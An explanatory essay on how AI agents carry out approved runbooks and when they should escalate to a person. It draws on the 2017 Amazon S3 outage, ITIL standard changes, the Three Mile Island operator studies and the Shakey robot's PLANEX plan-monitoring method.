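# How AI agents follow runbooks, and when they should stop and ask

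## What a runbook is and what its approval covers

A runbook is a written sequence of steps for a known operational situation, such as a full disk, a bad software release or a database that has stopped responding. People test and approve the steps in advance, so that whoever is on duty at the time does not have to invent a response. The practice goes back to the early days of aviation, according to *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023), customer guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Other organisations call much the same thing a playbook, standard operating procedure (SOP) or troubleshooting guide (TSG).

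Organisations now also give runbooks to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often with no person watching each one. They hope the agent will carry out decisions that people have already made. Whether it does depends on how many of those decisions the runbook contains and how the agent handles the rest, two problems that existed before AI agents.

### The Amazon S3 outage of 28 February 2017

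Amazon's S3 (Simple Storage Service) stores files and data for other companies' websites and software. On the morning of 28 February 2017, the S3 team was investigating why a billing system in the Northern Virginia region was running slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an authorised team member using an established playbook ran a command at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing relies on. The engineer entered one of the command's inputs incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended.

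Those servers supported two other subsystems. The index subsystem tracks the location of every object in the region, and S3 needs it to read, list, store or delete anything. The placement subsystem allocates storage for new data and can't work without the index. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests in the meantime. Other Amazon services that depend on S3 also had trouble, including the one that launches new virtual machines. The outage affected thousands of websites and apps, according to CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems*.

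AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, and restarting the subsystems and running safety checks on the stored metadata took longer than the team expected. The index subsystem began to serve some requests at 12:26 p.m. and recovered fully at 1:18. The placement subsystem recovered at 1:54, completing the recovery 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours, the team could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the console for editing it depended on S3.

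Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the engineer picked the wrong procedure or lacked permission to run it. The account doesn't include the playbook, so an outsider can't tell whether it called for double-checking the inputs. Most of the changes AWS reported were to its tools and systems. The tool now removes capacity more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. AWS also began to audit its other operational tools for similar checks. It brought forward work to split the index into smaller partitions, which speeds up recovery and reduces the blast radius (how much of a system one wrong action can damage), and it spread the dashboard's console over several regions. The tool's limit applies to anyone who runs the command, and would apply to an AI agent too, whereas a playbook instruction to check the input would have helped only if the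 engineer read it and checked correctly.

### The parts of a runbook

Most of the parts of a runbook have some counterpart in the outage, though a few stand out by their absence from AWS's account.

| Part | What it is | In the S3 outage |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The alert or observation that calls for this runbook | Billing ran more slowly than expected |
| Precondition | A fact that must hold before a step may run | Every subsystem keeps enough servers (the tool enforced this only afterwards) |
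| Step | One action in the sequence | Remove servers from a billing subsystem |
| Input | A value that changes from run to run | The values that determined which servers to remove |
| Expected result | What the operator should see if the step worked | A few servers gone, with S3 unaffected |
| Branch | What to do if the result is different | AWS mentions none |
| Stopping point | A place where the operator must halt | None took effect between the wrong input and the removal |
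| Escalation contact | The person who takes over the decision | AWS mentions none |

Real runbooks often lack some of these. The template AWS offers customers has fields for an identifier, a description with the desired outcome, tools, special permissions, author, date of last update and escalation contact, followed by numbered steps. It has no field for a trigger, a precondition or an expected result. AWS asks for guidance on errors and exceptions in the accompanying advice, but someone could fill in every field of the template without including any such guidance.

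AWS's *Runbook* gives a short example of updating a static website. The operator stages the new content, switches the site over to it, checks that it displays properly, and only then removes the old content. The check has an expected result, and AWS suggests adding steps for when it fails. Because the check comes before the old content is removed, the operator can still go back.

### Policies, runbooks and scripts

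A policy is looser than a runbook, which specifies actions and their order. The *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (AXELOS, 2020), part of a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines a policy as "formally documented management expectations and intentions" and a procedure as a documented way to carry out an activity. "Never leave the index with less than its minimum capacity" would be a policy. It rules out one response to slow billing without recommending any other, so two engineers who obey it can take different actions in different orders.

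Runbooks vary in how tightly they prescribe the operator's actions. The older *ITILV3 Glossary* (2011) distinguishes a procedure from a work instruction, which specifies the exact steps to follow. Organisations create work instructions only where they need that much detail. A runbook can fall anywhere between the two. A step that gives the full command leaves the operator little to decide, whereas "restart the service if it looks unhealthy" leaves much more to the operator's judgement.

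A script leaves nothing to decide when it runs, because its programmer chose every branch beforehand. AWS's *REL08-BP01 Use runbooks for standard activities such as deployment* recommends that teams start with a manual process that works, implement it in code, and let it run automatically where appropriate. If the written procedure asks for a "healthy" server, the programmer has to define "healthy" as a number or a test that a computer can evaluate. Every later run uses that definition, even where it is a bad one. And if the document warns against using the procedure during a data migration, the script will still run during one unless the programmer turned the warning into code.

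### How an agent carries out a step

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers put the model inside a program that gives it tools. A tool is a function with a name, a description and some parameters. For example, a tool that removes servers might take the name of a server group and the number of servers to remove. The model receives the runbook, the alert and whatever else the program supplies, then writes a structured request that names a tool and gives a value for each parameter. The program runs the function and adds the output to the text. The model processes the longer text and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

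The runbook reaches the model as prose, alongside a lot of other prose, and nothing in the basic loop checks that a request corresponds to a step. The model has to work out that "take the affected hosts out of rotation" means this function with these three host names. A programmer interprets the step once, when writing the script, but an agent interprets it on every run and may not do it the same way each time. This is a weakness, but it is also the main reason to use an agent. Given the warning about migrations and a log that shows one in progress, an agent can hold off without anyone having coded the check.

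An agent can make the same kind of mistake as the S3 engineer. If a model writes 300 where it should have written 3, the request is still well formed and the agent still has permission to make it. The surrounding program can refuse certain requests or hold them until a person accepts them. On-call agents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon have approval gates of this kind. A tool can also have its own limits, like the one AWS added in 2017. None of these safeguards depends on the model having understood the runbook.

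### What approval covers

When an organisation approves a runbook, it authorises actions before anyone requests them. IT service management has a developed form of this, called the standard change. In ITIL, a change is any addition, modification or removal that could affect a service, and a person or group called the change authority normally has to authorise it. AXELOS defines a standard change as a low-risk, pre-authorised change that is well understood and fully documented, and that staff can implement without further authorisation. The *ITILV3 Glossary* lists a password reset and the provision of standard equipment to a new employee as examples.

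AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* lists four marks of a standard change: a defined event triggers it, the actions are documented and proven, someone has authorized it in advance, and the risk is usually low. The same four appear in *Change Management*, Metro State University's rules for its own IT staff. ITIL has since been updated to Version 5. According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the new version at first left the ITIL 4 practice guides unchanged, with updates planned for the second half of 2026, some of which would add material on the use of AI.

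Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard* gives the most exact account of how pre-approval works, under the name "routine change". Approval of a procedure also covers its later uses, so staff need no new risk assessment or sign-off as long as authorised personnel use the procedure for its intended and documented purpose. Runs should differ little except in their parameters, and they should have almost no noticeable effect on users or dependent systems. Staff must still record each run and identify the procedure they used, and they must hold a review if the outcome is bad or unexpected.

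Approval on these terms covers a class of actions under stated conditions. In 2017, AWS's approval presumably covered removing a few servers from a billing subsystem. It did not cover removing a large part of the index's capacity, even though an authorised engineer did this by running the playbook's command. Similarly, an agent whose log shows that it "followed the runbook" may still have taken an action that was not approved.

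Organisations also have to decide which procedures to treat this way. Virginia Tech scores each procedure on six questions and takes the highest score as the overall risk. A change is high-risk if its failure would directly affect revenue, or if staff can neither test it in a representative environment nor easily undo it. High-risk changes can never be routine. Removing S3 servers in 2017 would probably have scored high on the revenue question, because a failure could stop a service that customers pay for. But AWS had relied on removing and replacing capacity as a core operational process since S3 began. The minimum-capacity check partly reconciles the two views by making the worst outcome much less severe.

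The University of Texas at Austin's *Change Management FAQ* says staff may propose a change as standard once its three most recent consecutive runs have succeeded. That is a fairly weak test of whether a procedure is proven. If runs are independent, a procedure that fails one time in five will pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A longer record helps, but only for the situations it contains. AWS had years of experience with removing capacity but no recent experience of a full restart at the size S3 had reached, which the mistake made necessary.

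Approvals also age. A standard change needs a full risk assessment only when someone creates it, or modifies it after a business change or an incident, as Mathenge and Hall, in *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, explain. In between, the system can change a great deal under a procedure whose text and approval stay the same. Virginia Tech recommends periodic reassessment for this reason, and AWS counts runbooks that drift out of step with their systems among the common bad practices. (Some runbooks have defects that reviewers could have caught at the start, as researchers found with Microsoft's troubleshooting guides.)

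It is less clear how this extends to an AI agent. AWS argues that once an organisation has certified a deployment pipeline, the automated sequence that tests and releases software, the pipeline may release changes on demand, because every change must complete all the required steps. Virginia Tech allows people, automation or both to carry out a routine change, and its approval gives authority to designated roles or persons. An agent does not fit either arrangement well. It can skip a step, which a certified pipeline cannot, and it has to interpret the runbook's text, so three clean runs by an experienced engineer are weak evidence of what the agent will do on the fourth. An organisation that wants its existing approvals to cover an agent would do well to test the procedure again with the agent running it, and to name the agent among those who may use it.

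### The discretion that remains

Even after a good approval, whoever runs the procedure still has to make several judgements, starting with which runbook to use. AWS separates playbooks, which guide an investigation, from runbooks, which fix what the investigation found. The S3 team's "playbook" didn't quite fit this distinction, because it included a command for removing servers. AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues* recommends that a playbook point to the right runbook once the engineer has found the root cause, and that it contain an escalation plan in case the engineer can't find the cause. The choice of runbook therefore depends on the diagnosis, and if that is wrong, following the steps perfectly will not help and may do damage.

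The operator also fills in the inputs, and in the S3 outage all the harm came from this step. Virginia Tech's description of runs as varying little "apart from changes in parameters" makes it sound minor.

Conditions also require judgment. Some are numeric, so the operator only has to read a gauge, though someone still has to decide whether the gauge is working. Others use terms like "healthy", "stable" or "low traffic", and two competent people can disagree about whether those apply.

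Last, someone has to decide whether a step has succeeded, which takes more than checking for error messages. The University of Texas at Austin counts a change as unsuccessful if it departed significantly from the plan, caused an incident or failed to achieve the desired outcome, and any of these can happen without an error message. In the website example, an operator who accepts the new pages too quickly goes on to delete the old ones.

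AWS's method for finding gaps in a new runbook is to have a colleague run it, then fix whatever is missing or unclear. This takes little effort and is surely worth doing. But a colleague on the same team knows a lot that the page omits, such as which dashboard to trust and which server always reports late, and may fill it in without noticing. An agent has only the text and what its tools return, so a runbook can pass this test and still be unclear to an agent.

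An operator who can't settle one of these judgements can escalate instead. AXELOS uses "escalation" broadly, to mean sharing awareness of an issue or transferring ownership of it. A narrower sense is more useful for agents, in which the agent hands the decision and the evidence it has gathered to a person, and does not act.

### A database failover

An invented example shows how much can hang on these judgements in even a short runbook. An online shop keeps its orders in a database on one server, the primary, which accepts all changes. A second server, the replica, copies each change a moment later. If the primary breaks down, the shop can switch to the replica, which engineers call a failover. Suppose that the shop has tested these steps and approved them as a standard change:

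1. Confirm that the primary is unreachable.
2. Confirm that the replica is less than 10 seconds behind.
3. Isolate the primary.
4. Promote the replica.
5. Redirect traffic.

Steps 1 and 2 check the system without changing it. Step 3 cuts off the primary so that it can't come back online and keep accepting orders after the replica has taken over. Otherwise, the shop could end up with two databases that hold different orders and no easy way to merge them. Step 4 makes the replica accept changes, and step 5 points the shop's software at it.

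The 10-second limit in step 2 is a business decision by someone at the shop about how many lost orders to tolerate. Any order that the primary accepted but the replica had not yet copied will be missing after the switch. At 20 orders a second, a lag of 10 seconds means about 200 lost orders. ITIL's term for this kind of limit is a recovery point objective.

A script could run all five steps once a programmer had decided how to test for "unreachable", but an agent that has only the five lines must choose the test itself. If the agent's own machine has lost its network connection, the primary will seem unreachable even while customers are still using it. The replica's lag is even harder to determine, because the agent can't compare the replica with a primary that doesn't answer. It may have to rely on an old measurement, and a lag of 8 seconds measured five minutes before the crash doesn't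 show how far behind the replica was when the primary failed.

A trustworthy reading of 12 seconds would be much simpler. The precondition fails, so the approval does not cover step 3, even if 12 seems close to 10. The agent knows that it may not go on, but the runbook has no instructions for what to do instead and names nobody to call.

The consequences of stopping also change as the agent moves through the steps. After step 2 the agent has changed nothing, so it can pass the decision to a person and leave the shop as it found it. After step 3 the shop cannot take orders, and if the primary was healthy all along, the agent has caused the outage. If the agent then meets an error at step 4 and simply halts, orders stay blocked until somebody intervenes.

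## Three Mile Island and the rewriting of nuclear emergency procedures

The agent in the failover example could stop safely after step 2. Nuclear operators rarely have that option, because a reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and they have to keep it cool while they work out what has gone wrong. Their emergency procedures therefore have to be useful to people who may not yet know which emergency they are in. The procedures of the 1970s often weren't, as the industry learned on 28 March 1979, when the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, this was the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although its small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

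### How the operators came to reduce the cooling

In a plant of this type, water under high pressure (the coolant) carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There the heat boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, keeps the pressure high enough for the coolant to stay liquid. The operators had no gauge for the amount of water around the core, so they judged it from the water level in the pressurizer.

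| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 4:00 a.m.) | The feedwater pumps and the turbine shut down |
| 3 seconds | Pressure reaches 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), 100 above normal, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | Pressure is low enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Falling pressure starts the high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system |
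| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and cut the flow from the other |
| 8 minutes | Operators find closed valves on both emergency feedwater lines and open them |
| 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes | Operators stop the four main coolant pumps, which are vibrating badly |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve, which ends the leak |

The level gauge was misleading because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As steam escaped, the pressure dropped and coolant elsewhere began to boil. The pockets of steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the measured level rose while the plant was losing water. A control panel light also suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it only indicated that the valve had received the signal to close.

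Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control. The operators' procedure for a coolant leak described pressure and level falling together, and the simulator they had trained on could not reproduce falling pressure with a rising level. When they saw this combination in the plant, they acted on the level and cut the injection.

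The operators did have one written instruction that could have helped, which was to close the backup valve if the relief valve's drain pipe reached 130°F. But a small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, and they had become used to readings near 200°F. When the temperature rose well above that, they discounted the reading.

In the first 100 minutes the plant lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the total, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Leaving the injection pumps on would have kept the accident to a minor inconvenience for the plant's owner. The President's Commission that investigated, often called the Kemeny Commission, found that the operators had acted improperly and that deficient training had left them unprepared.

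### The warning from Davis-Besse

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the injection. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so there was little heat to remove, and the core was unharmed.

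Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, saw that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell customers to keep the injection running until the coolant was safely below its boiling point. Colleagues worried that this would fill the pressurizer, the question went unresolved, and no corrected guidance reached the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident. A rule like Virginia Tech's, that every bad outcome must lead to a review, would not have been enough here, because people did review the event and Dunn's correct answer still never made it into the procedures at other plants.

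### Procedures that do not start with a diagnosis

Before the accident, emergency procedures were mostly event-based. A plant had a separate procedure for each event, such as a pipe break or a loss of feedwater, and operators had to identify the event before choosing a procedure. At Three Mile Island, a loss of feedwater and a coolant leak occurred together. Operators who hadn't recognised the leak had no reason to open the leak procedure.

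With a symptom-based procedure, operators respond instead to readings that show a safety function is failing, whatever the cause. A reactor stays safe as long as a few of these functions hold, such as keeping the chain reaction shut down, cooling the core and having somewhere for the heat to go. At Three Mile Island the useful reading would have been subcooling, the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point at the current pressure. If that margin disappears, the coolant is about to boil, and operators can tell that the core needs more water even if they don't know where the leak is.

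The NRC pushed the industry in this direction with two documents. Item I.C.1 of NUREG-0737 (1980), a list of post-accident requirements, made plant owners reanalyse possible accidents, this time including multiple failures and operator errors, and revise their emergency procedures to match. NUREG-0899 (1982) gave guidelines for writing the new procedures. Plants were to organise them around safety functions so that operators could respond before diagnosing the event. Plants were also expected to test the procedures and train operators to use them.

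The resulting procedures were more complete than many of the runbooks in the previous section. A step typically gives a check and its expected result, and a second column, headed "response not obtained", lists what to do if the result is different. A foldout page lists conditions for starting emergency injection that apply whichever step the crew has reached. Plants also kept procedures for particular events, so crews still relied partly on diagnosis to choose a procedure.

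### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied how much reasoning such procedures still leave to the operators. They did the research for the NRC on the training simulators of two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant, most with four or five members, went through two emergencies each. The researchers analysed video of 38 runs.

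| Emergency | Runs | What the written steps left open |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaks into a low-pressure cooling system (plant 1) | 11 | One step told crews to find and isolate the leak, without saying how |
| A similar leak spreads to a further system (plant 2) | 9 | A procedure for the first leak existed, but eight crews had no written route to it |
| Feedwater fails and a relief valve leaks (plant 1) | 8 | Nothing on finding the leak, and only a vague caution about injection |
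| The same, but crews restore the feedwater (plant 2) | 10 | Some later steps would have undone the repair |

Timing kept eight crews from being directed to the right procedure in the second emergency. One step sent crews there if there was radiation in an auxiliary building, but six crews reached that step before the radiation appeared, and the rules gave them no basis for going back when it did. Two more crews had left for another procedure before reaching the step. Three of the eight crews consulted the right procedure on their own judgment.

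The third emergency was close to a rerun of Three Mile Island, with a relief valve that leaked while its indicator read closed. Five of the eight crews identified the leak, and four of those closed the backup valve. The procedure had earlier told all of them to block the automatic start of injection, and a caution added that they might need to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Conditions did degrade. Yet six of the eight crews said afterwards that they had believed they must wait for an explicit criterion, such as the water in the reactor vessel falling below 40%. The caution was meant to give them discretion, and they took it to refer to a number somewhere else in the procedures. (At the other plant, some crews thought a pressurizer level below 17% was already bad enough to consider injection.)

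There was a case for waiting, because injection would have made it harder to restore the feedwater. But few crews showed signs of weighing this against the risk of waiting. The researchers ended the runs before the level reached 40%, so nobody knows whether the crews would have waited that long.

In the fourth emergency, crews got the feedwater back by an unusual route, and the rules then returned them to an earlier procedure. One step was to close the valves they had just opened, but all eight crews that got this far left them open. Another step called for injection if the pressure was below 1,830 psi. All seven crews that reached it skipped it because they thought only their own rapid cooling of the plant had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but the other two were wrong because they also had a leaking relief valve.

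One of those two crews probably provides the study's best evidence for symptom-based rules. The shift supervisor had wrongly judged that there was no leak. Later the crew's technical adviser noticed that subcooling was too low, which was one of the conditions on the foldout page, and the crew started injection without needing a correct diagnosis. The page's condition for a low pressurizer level did not apply, because by then the level was rising, as it had at Three Mile Island. In the other crew, the person directing the response had not noticed the low subcooling when the run ended. Everyone else in that crew knew the scenario in advance and had been told to leave the interpretation to him.

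These rules also give false alarms. Five crews without a leak met the foldout page's condition for a low pressurizer level, and one of them started an unnecessary injection.

Roth and colleagues chose these emergencies to be hard, so the results don't indicate how often procedures fall short in ordinary use. The researchers considered three interpretations: that these particular procedures needed rewriting, that the procedures were meant only to protect the core and not to give the best response, or that no set of procedures can anticipate everything. They favoured the third, mainly on evidence from real incidents, but acknowledged that their own results didn't settle the question. The second interpretation also has some support. By the researchers' account, crews that followed the steps by rote would eventually have reached actions that prevented severe core damage, but only after the plant's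 condition had become considerably worse.

### Dekker's two kinds of failure

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes two ways people can go wrong with a procedure. They can stick to it despite signs that it no longer fits, or they can depart from it without knowing enough and make things worse. Others later blame them for inflexibility in the first case and disobedience in the second. The Three Mile Island operators made both mistakes within minutes. They kept acting on what they had learned about a full pressurizer, and they disregarded a written temperature limit that would have led them to the leak.

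Dekker's main example is the 1998 Swissair crash near Halifax, Nova Scotia, which killed all 229 people on board. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and dump fuel early, while the captain insisted on working through the checklists. The crash illustrates the dilemma well but is weak evidence that adapting would have helped, because Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2003 that the fire left too little time for a safe landing at Halifax, even if the crew had headed straight there.

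Dekker's argument about strictness is stronger. If an organisation presses people harder to comply, they will want more evidence before they depart from a procedure. That should prevent some bad adaptations, but people will also fail to adapt more often, because gathering evidence takes time that an emergency may not allow. He also points out that finding violations before accidents proves little, since people deviate from procedures about as often when everything turns out well.

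The simulator runs offer a rough test of strict compliance. At the low-pressure step, it would have made all seven crews start injection. That would have been right for two crews, but for the other five it would have been unnecessary and risked losing the feedwater again. At the feedwater valves, strict compliance would have been wrong for all eight crews. But strict attention to the foldout page rescued the crew with the misdiagnosed leak, and strict attention to the drain-pipe limit might well have saved the core at Three Mile Island. A strict rule therefore seems to work best when a direct reading shows that a safety function is in danger, and worst when a step rests on an assumption about the plant that is no longer true.

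None of this shows whether strict compliance is the better policy overall. That depends on how often each kind of failure happens and how much harm it does, which neither Dekker nor Roth and colleagues measured outside a handful of cases. Dekker would rather train people to adapt well, though he concedes that how to do so "remains elusive". A strict rule may still do less harm when an operator adapts badly and can't quickly improve.

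Before skipping the injection step, most of the operators directing the response asked for and got the shift supervisor's agreement. This small-scale escalation took a minute or two. It did not guarantee the right answer, since one supervisor ruled out a leak that was real.

### What carries over to a software agent

The crews knew a great deal that was not in the steps. One step had operators check whether steam generator pressures were "stable or increasing", and they had learned to answer yes even when the pressures were falling, if the fall came from their own controlled cooling. An agent with only the text would probably answer no and take the wrong branch. Giving the agent the background documents might fix this case, but somebody would have to know that it needed them.

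A crew also has several people who can disagree. In the first emergency, three crews replaced an implausible explanation of the leak with a better one, and each time the better one came from someone who hadn't proposed the original. An agent that rechecks its own conclusion lacks that independence, and several copies of one model may well share a mistake.

Software also has advantages, particularly in monitoring alarms. Six of the 11 crews in the first emergency were unaware of an early alarm that pointed to the leak, whereas a program can check every alarm. In an earlier exercise, researchers ran an AI program called the Cognitive Environment Simulation on two versions of the leak. It detected disturbances sooner than human crews and traced their consequences more thoroughly. However, the comparison used only one two-person crew for each version, and the program did not have to follow the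 emergency procedures during its diagnosis. Its developers tried to improve its ability to follow them but did not finish in time for the 1994 study.

Operators are personally accountable for their actions. One who thought a required injection would do no good still hesitated to skip it, saying "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble here". An AI agent can't lose a licence, so any similar caution has to come from its training, its instructions or limits in its tools.

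The biggest difference may be that a reactor keeps heating up while its operators think, so its procedures must always give them a next action, even a crude one. Many software tasks can wait for an answer with little harm, so asking is a much better option for an agent than it was for these crews, at least until the agent has taken a step that can't be left half done.

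## The Shakey robot's test of whether a plan still applies

The simulator crews had to judge for themselves whether a written step still suited the state of the plant. A few years before Three Mile Island, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute in California wrote PLANEX, a program that makes a similar judgement automatically. It ran on Shakey, a robot about the size of a small refrigerator that pushed boxes from room to room. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how PLANEX supervised a plan while the robot carried it out.

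Shakey's movements and sensors were imprecise, and the rooms did not always match its stored description of them. Replanning after every step would have dealt with this, but planning a single task took the computer 3 to 14 minutes in the experiments. PLANEX therefore had to check whether the existing plan would still work.

### Preconditions, effects and kernels

Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, described each action the robot could take by its preconditions and its effects, which were the facts the action would make true or false. To push a box through a door, for example, the robot and the box must be in the same room, and the door must lead to the target room. Afterwards both are in the target room and neither is in the old one. STRIPS assumed that the action changed nothing else.

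From these descriptions PLANEX computed a kernel for each point in the plan. A kernel is the set of facts that must be true now for the rest of the plan to work. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gives the calculation, which runs backwards from the goal. The last kernel is the goal itself. The kernel before any step contains that step's preconditions, plus whatever the next kernel requires that the step does not itself make true:

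Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ)

Here Kᵢ is the kernel before step i, Pᵢ is the step's preconditions and Aᵢ is the facts it adds. If Kᵢ is true, and every action has the effects in its description, the robot can run the steps from i onwards and will reach the goal.

Three steps in the shop's database failover change the system: isolating the primary, promoting the replica and redirecting traffic. The two checks before them become preconditions. U means that the primary is unreachable, and L means that the replica is less than 10 seconds behind. Isolating the primary requires U. Promoting the replica requires L and an isolated primary, and redirecting traffic requires an isolated primary and a promoted replica. The goal is for traffic to reach the promoted replica while the old primary stays isolated.

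Fikes and his colleagues stored plans in what they called a triangle table. This one shows the failover, with only the facts that a step or the goal needs:

| Needed for | True at the start | Added by isolation | Added by promotion | Added by redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | U | | | |
| Promotion | L | isolated | | |
| Redirection | | isolated | promoted | |
| Goal | | isolated | promoted | redirected |

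The kernel before a step consists of the entries in that step's row and every row below it, limited to the columns for the start and for earlier steps. The bottom row is the goal. The kernel is {U, L} before isolation, {isolated, L} before promotion and {isolated, promoted} before redirection.

The first kernel includes L because promotion requires it and isolation doesn't make it true. Isolation itself would work even if the replica were hours behind. An agent that checked only each step's own preconditions could therefore isolate the primary, which stops the shop from taking orders, and only then discover that it isn't allowed to promote the replica.

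Kernels also omit facts that no longer matter. The kernel after isolation omits U, because an isolated primary can't accept orders whether it is healthy or not. The kernel after promotion omits L, because any missing orders are already lost by then.

### Searching backwards from the goal

PLANEX repeated a short loop:

1. Test the kernels in order, from the goal back to the first, and stop at one that is true.
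2. If it is the goal, finish.
3. If it is any other kernel, run the step that comes right after it, observe the result and go back to 1.
4. If no kernel is true, make a new plan.

Suppose a colleague has already isolated the primary when the agent starts, and the replica is 4 seconds behind. The goal and {isolated, promoted} are not true yet, but {isolated, L} is, so the executor promotes the replica without running the isolation command.

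Fikes gives a longer example in which Shakey must push three boxes together using a faulty map. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into an unmapped box. The same kernel is still true, so PLANEX repeats the step with a route around the obstacle. The robot then finds that the first box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips the push. Next, a door that the map shows as open turns out to be closed. No kernel is true now, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors, and PLANEX then resumes the original plan at its final step.

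A simpler executor would test only the kernel that should be true next. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) points out that this executor would not detect that a step had become unnecessary, or that repeating an earlier step would fix the problem. It would still detect that something was wrong, unlike an executor that checks the conditions only once, at the start.

In the failover, suppose the replica is 4 seconds behind when the agent checks, and then copying stalls. The primary is healthy and only the agent has lost contact with it, so the primary keeps accepting orders until the isolation takes effect. By then the replica is 40 seconds behind. An agent that relies on its first check will promote the replica anyway, and at 20 orders a second the shop will lose about 800 orders, when its limit allowed for 200.

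PLANEX would test the kernels again before promotion, and none would hold. The goal and {isolated, promoted} are false because nobody has promoted the replica, and {isolated, L} and {U, L} are false because of the lag.

Fikes's published algorithm puts no limit on retries, so an agent would need its own rule for when to stop. If the promotion command fails and changes nothing, {isolated, L} stays true and the executor will keep issuing the command indefinitely. Shakey's second attempt made sense because the robot had learned about the obstacle in the meantime. An agent that learns nothing new from its failures should probably stop after the second or third.

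### Replanning or escalating

When no kernel was true, PLANEX gave STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, so that STRIPS might find a short sequence of actions that would return the robot to its original plan. For the failover, that sequence might be to reconnect the primary, let the replica catch up and isolate the primary again. This may well be the best option, but nobody at the shop has tested or approved it, and the agent may not know whether the primary is fit to reconnect. An agent limited to approved steps should therefore escalate.

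The kernels also let the agent describe the situation precisely when it hands over to a person. It can report that the primary is isolated, that the replica has not yet been promoted and is 40 seconds behind when the limit is 10, and that the shop is taking no orders. The person can then decide whether to accept the loss of about 800 orders or reconnect the primary.

Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that Shakey's preference for its existing plan rested on the assumption that replanning takes a lot of computation. A language model can write a new plan in seconds, and *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends calling one after every step to decide whether to continue, write a new plan or finish. That seems reasonable for a task with no approved procedure. With a runbook, though, the main objection to a new plan is that nobody has authorised it, however quickly it was written. STRIPS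 also proved that its new plan would reach the goal if the action descriptions were right, whereas a language model's plan comes with no proof unless another program supplies one.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent replan within limits that people have reviewed. The system runs the agent's plan through an automated verifier before the agent uses any tools, then checks each tool call against written rules as the agent makes it. If a call is blocked, the agent looks for another branch of the plan. If there isn't one, it falls back on its own reasoning, with the checks still in force. Over 207 tasks and four models, the agents broke none of the written rules, while the best of the other methods complied at most 93% of the time.

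Another approach is to write the exceptions into the runbook. In *StateM* (2026), a runbook is a graph of states, with checks that must pass before the agent moves from one state to the next. If a check fails, the run stays in its current state. The runbook's author can add a route to a repair state for failed tests, and another to a state where the run waits for a person's approval. The shop could add a state for "isolated, but the replica is too far behind", with the name of someone to call.

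Sometimes an agent can continue without making a new plan or asking a person. When a box blocked a door in one of Shakey's experiments, PLANEX kept the same plan but changed the plan's inputs to send the robot through a different room. Similarly, if the shop has a second replica that is only 3 seconds behind, the agent could promote that one, provided the approval covers any replica, not just one named server.

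How often an existing plan survives a surprise seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, Little and Muise (2026) tested a modern descendant of the kernel method on eight kinds of planning problem. They changed one fact at a random point in each simulated run and checked whether some remaining part of the plan would still reach the goal. It did in 72% of runs on the smallest electricity network problem, but in only 0.25% on the smallest Sokoban puzzle. On a maze problem, the rate fell from 41% for the smallest maze to 0.2% for the largest. Little and Muise put the overall rate at roughly half, though only two of the 16 rates they list for the smallest and largest problems are above 50%. Random changes to puzzles are a poor guide to real incidents, so these figures can't predict how often an on-call agent would have to escalate. The test also sometimes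 demands more than is necessary and rejects a plan that would have worked, so an agent that used it would ask for help more often than it needed to.

### What a runbook would have to contain

To compute kernels for a runbook, someone has to write down every precondition and effect, and prose runbooks often leave these out, as AWS's template does. Babu and Iyer (2026) write in *Contract2Tool* that descriptions of software tools have a similar gap, because they explain how to call a tool but not when it is appropriate. They had language models infer the missing preconditions and effects from documentation and records of past runs. On an artificial benchmark of 100 tools, agents completed 98% of tasks with the inferred descriptions and 99% with the correct ones. However, the records came mostly from successful runs, which don't show that a tool depends on a condition if that condition held every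 time.

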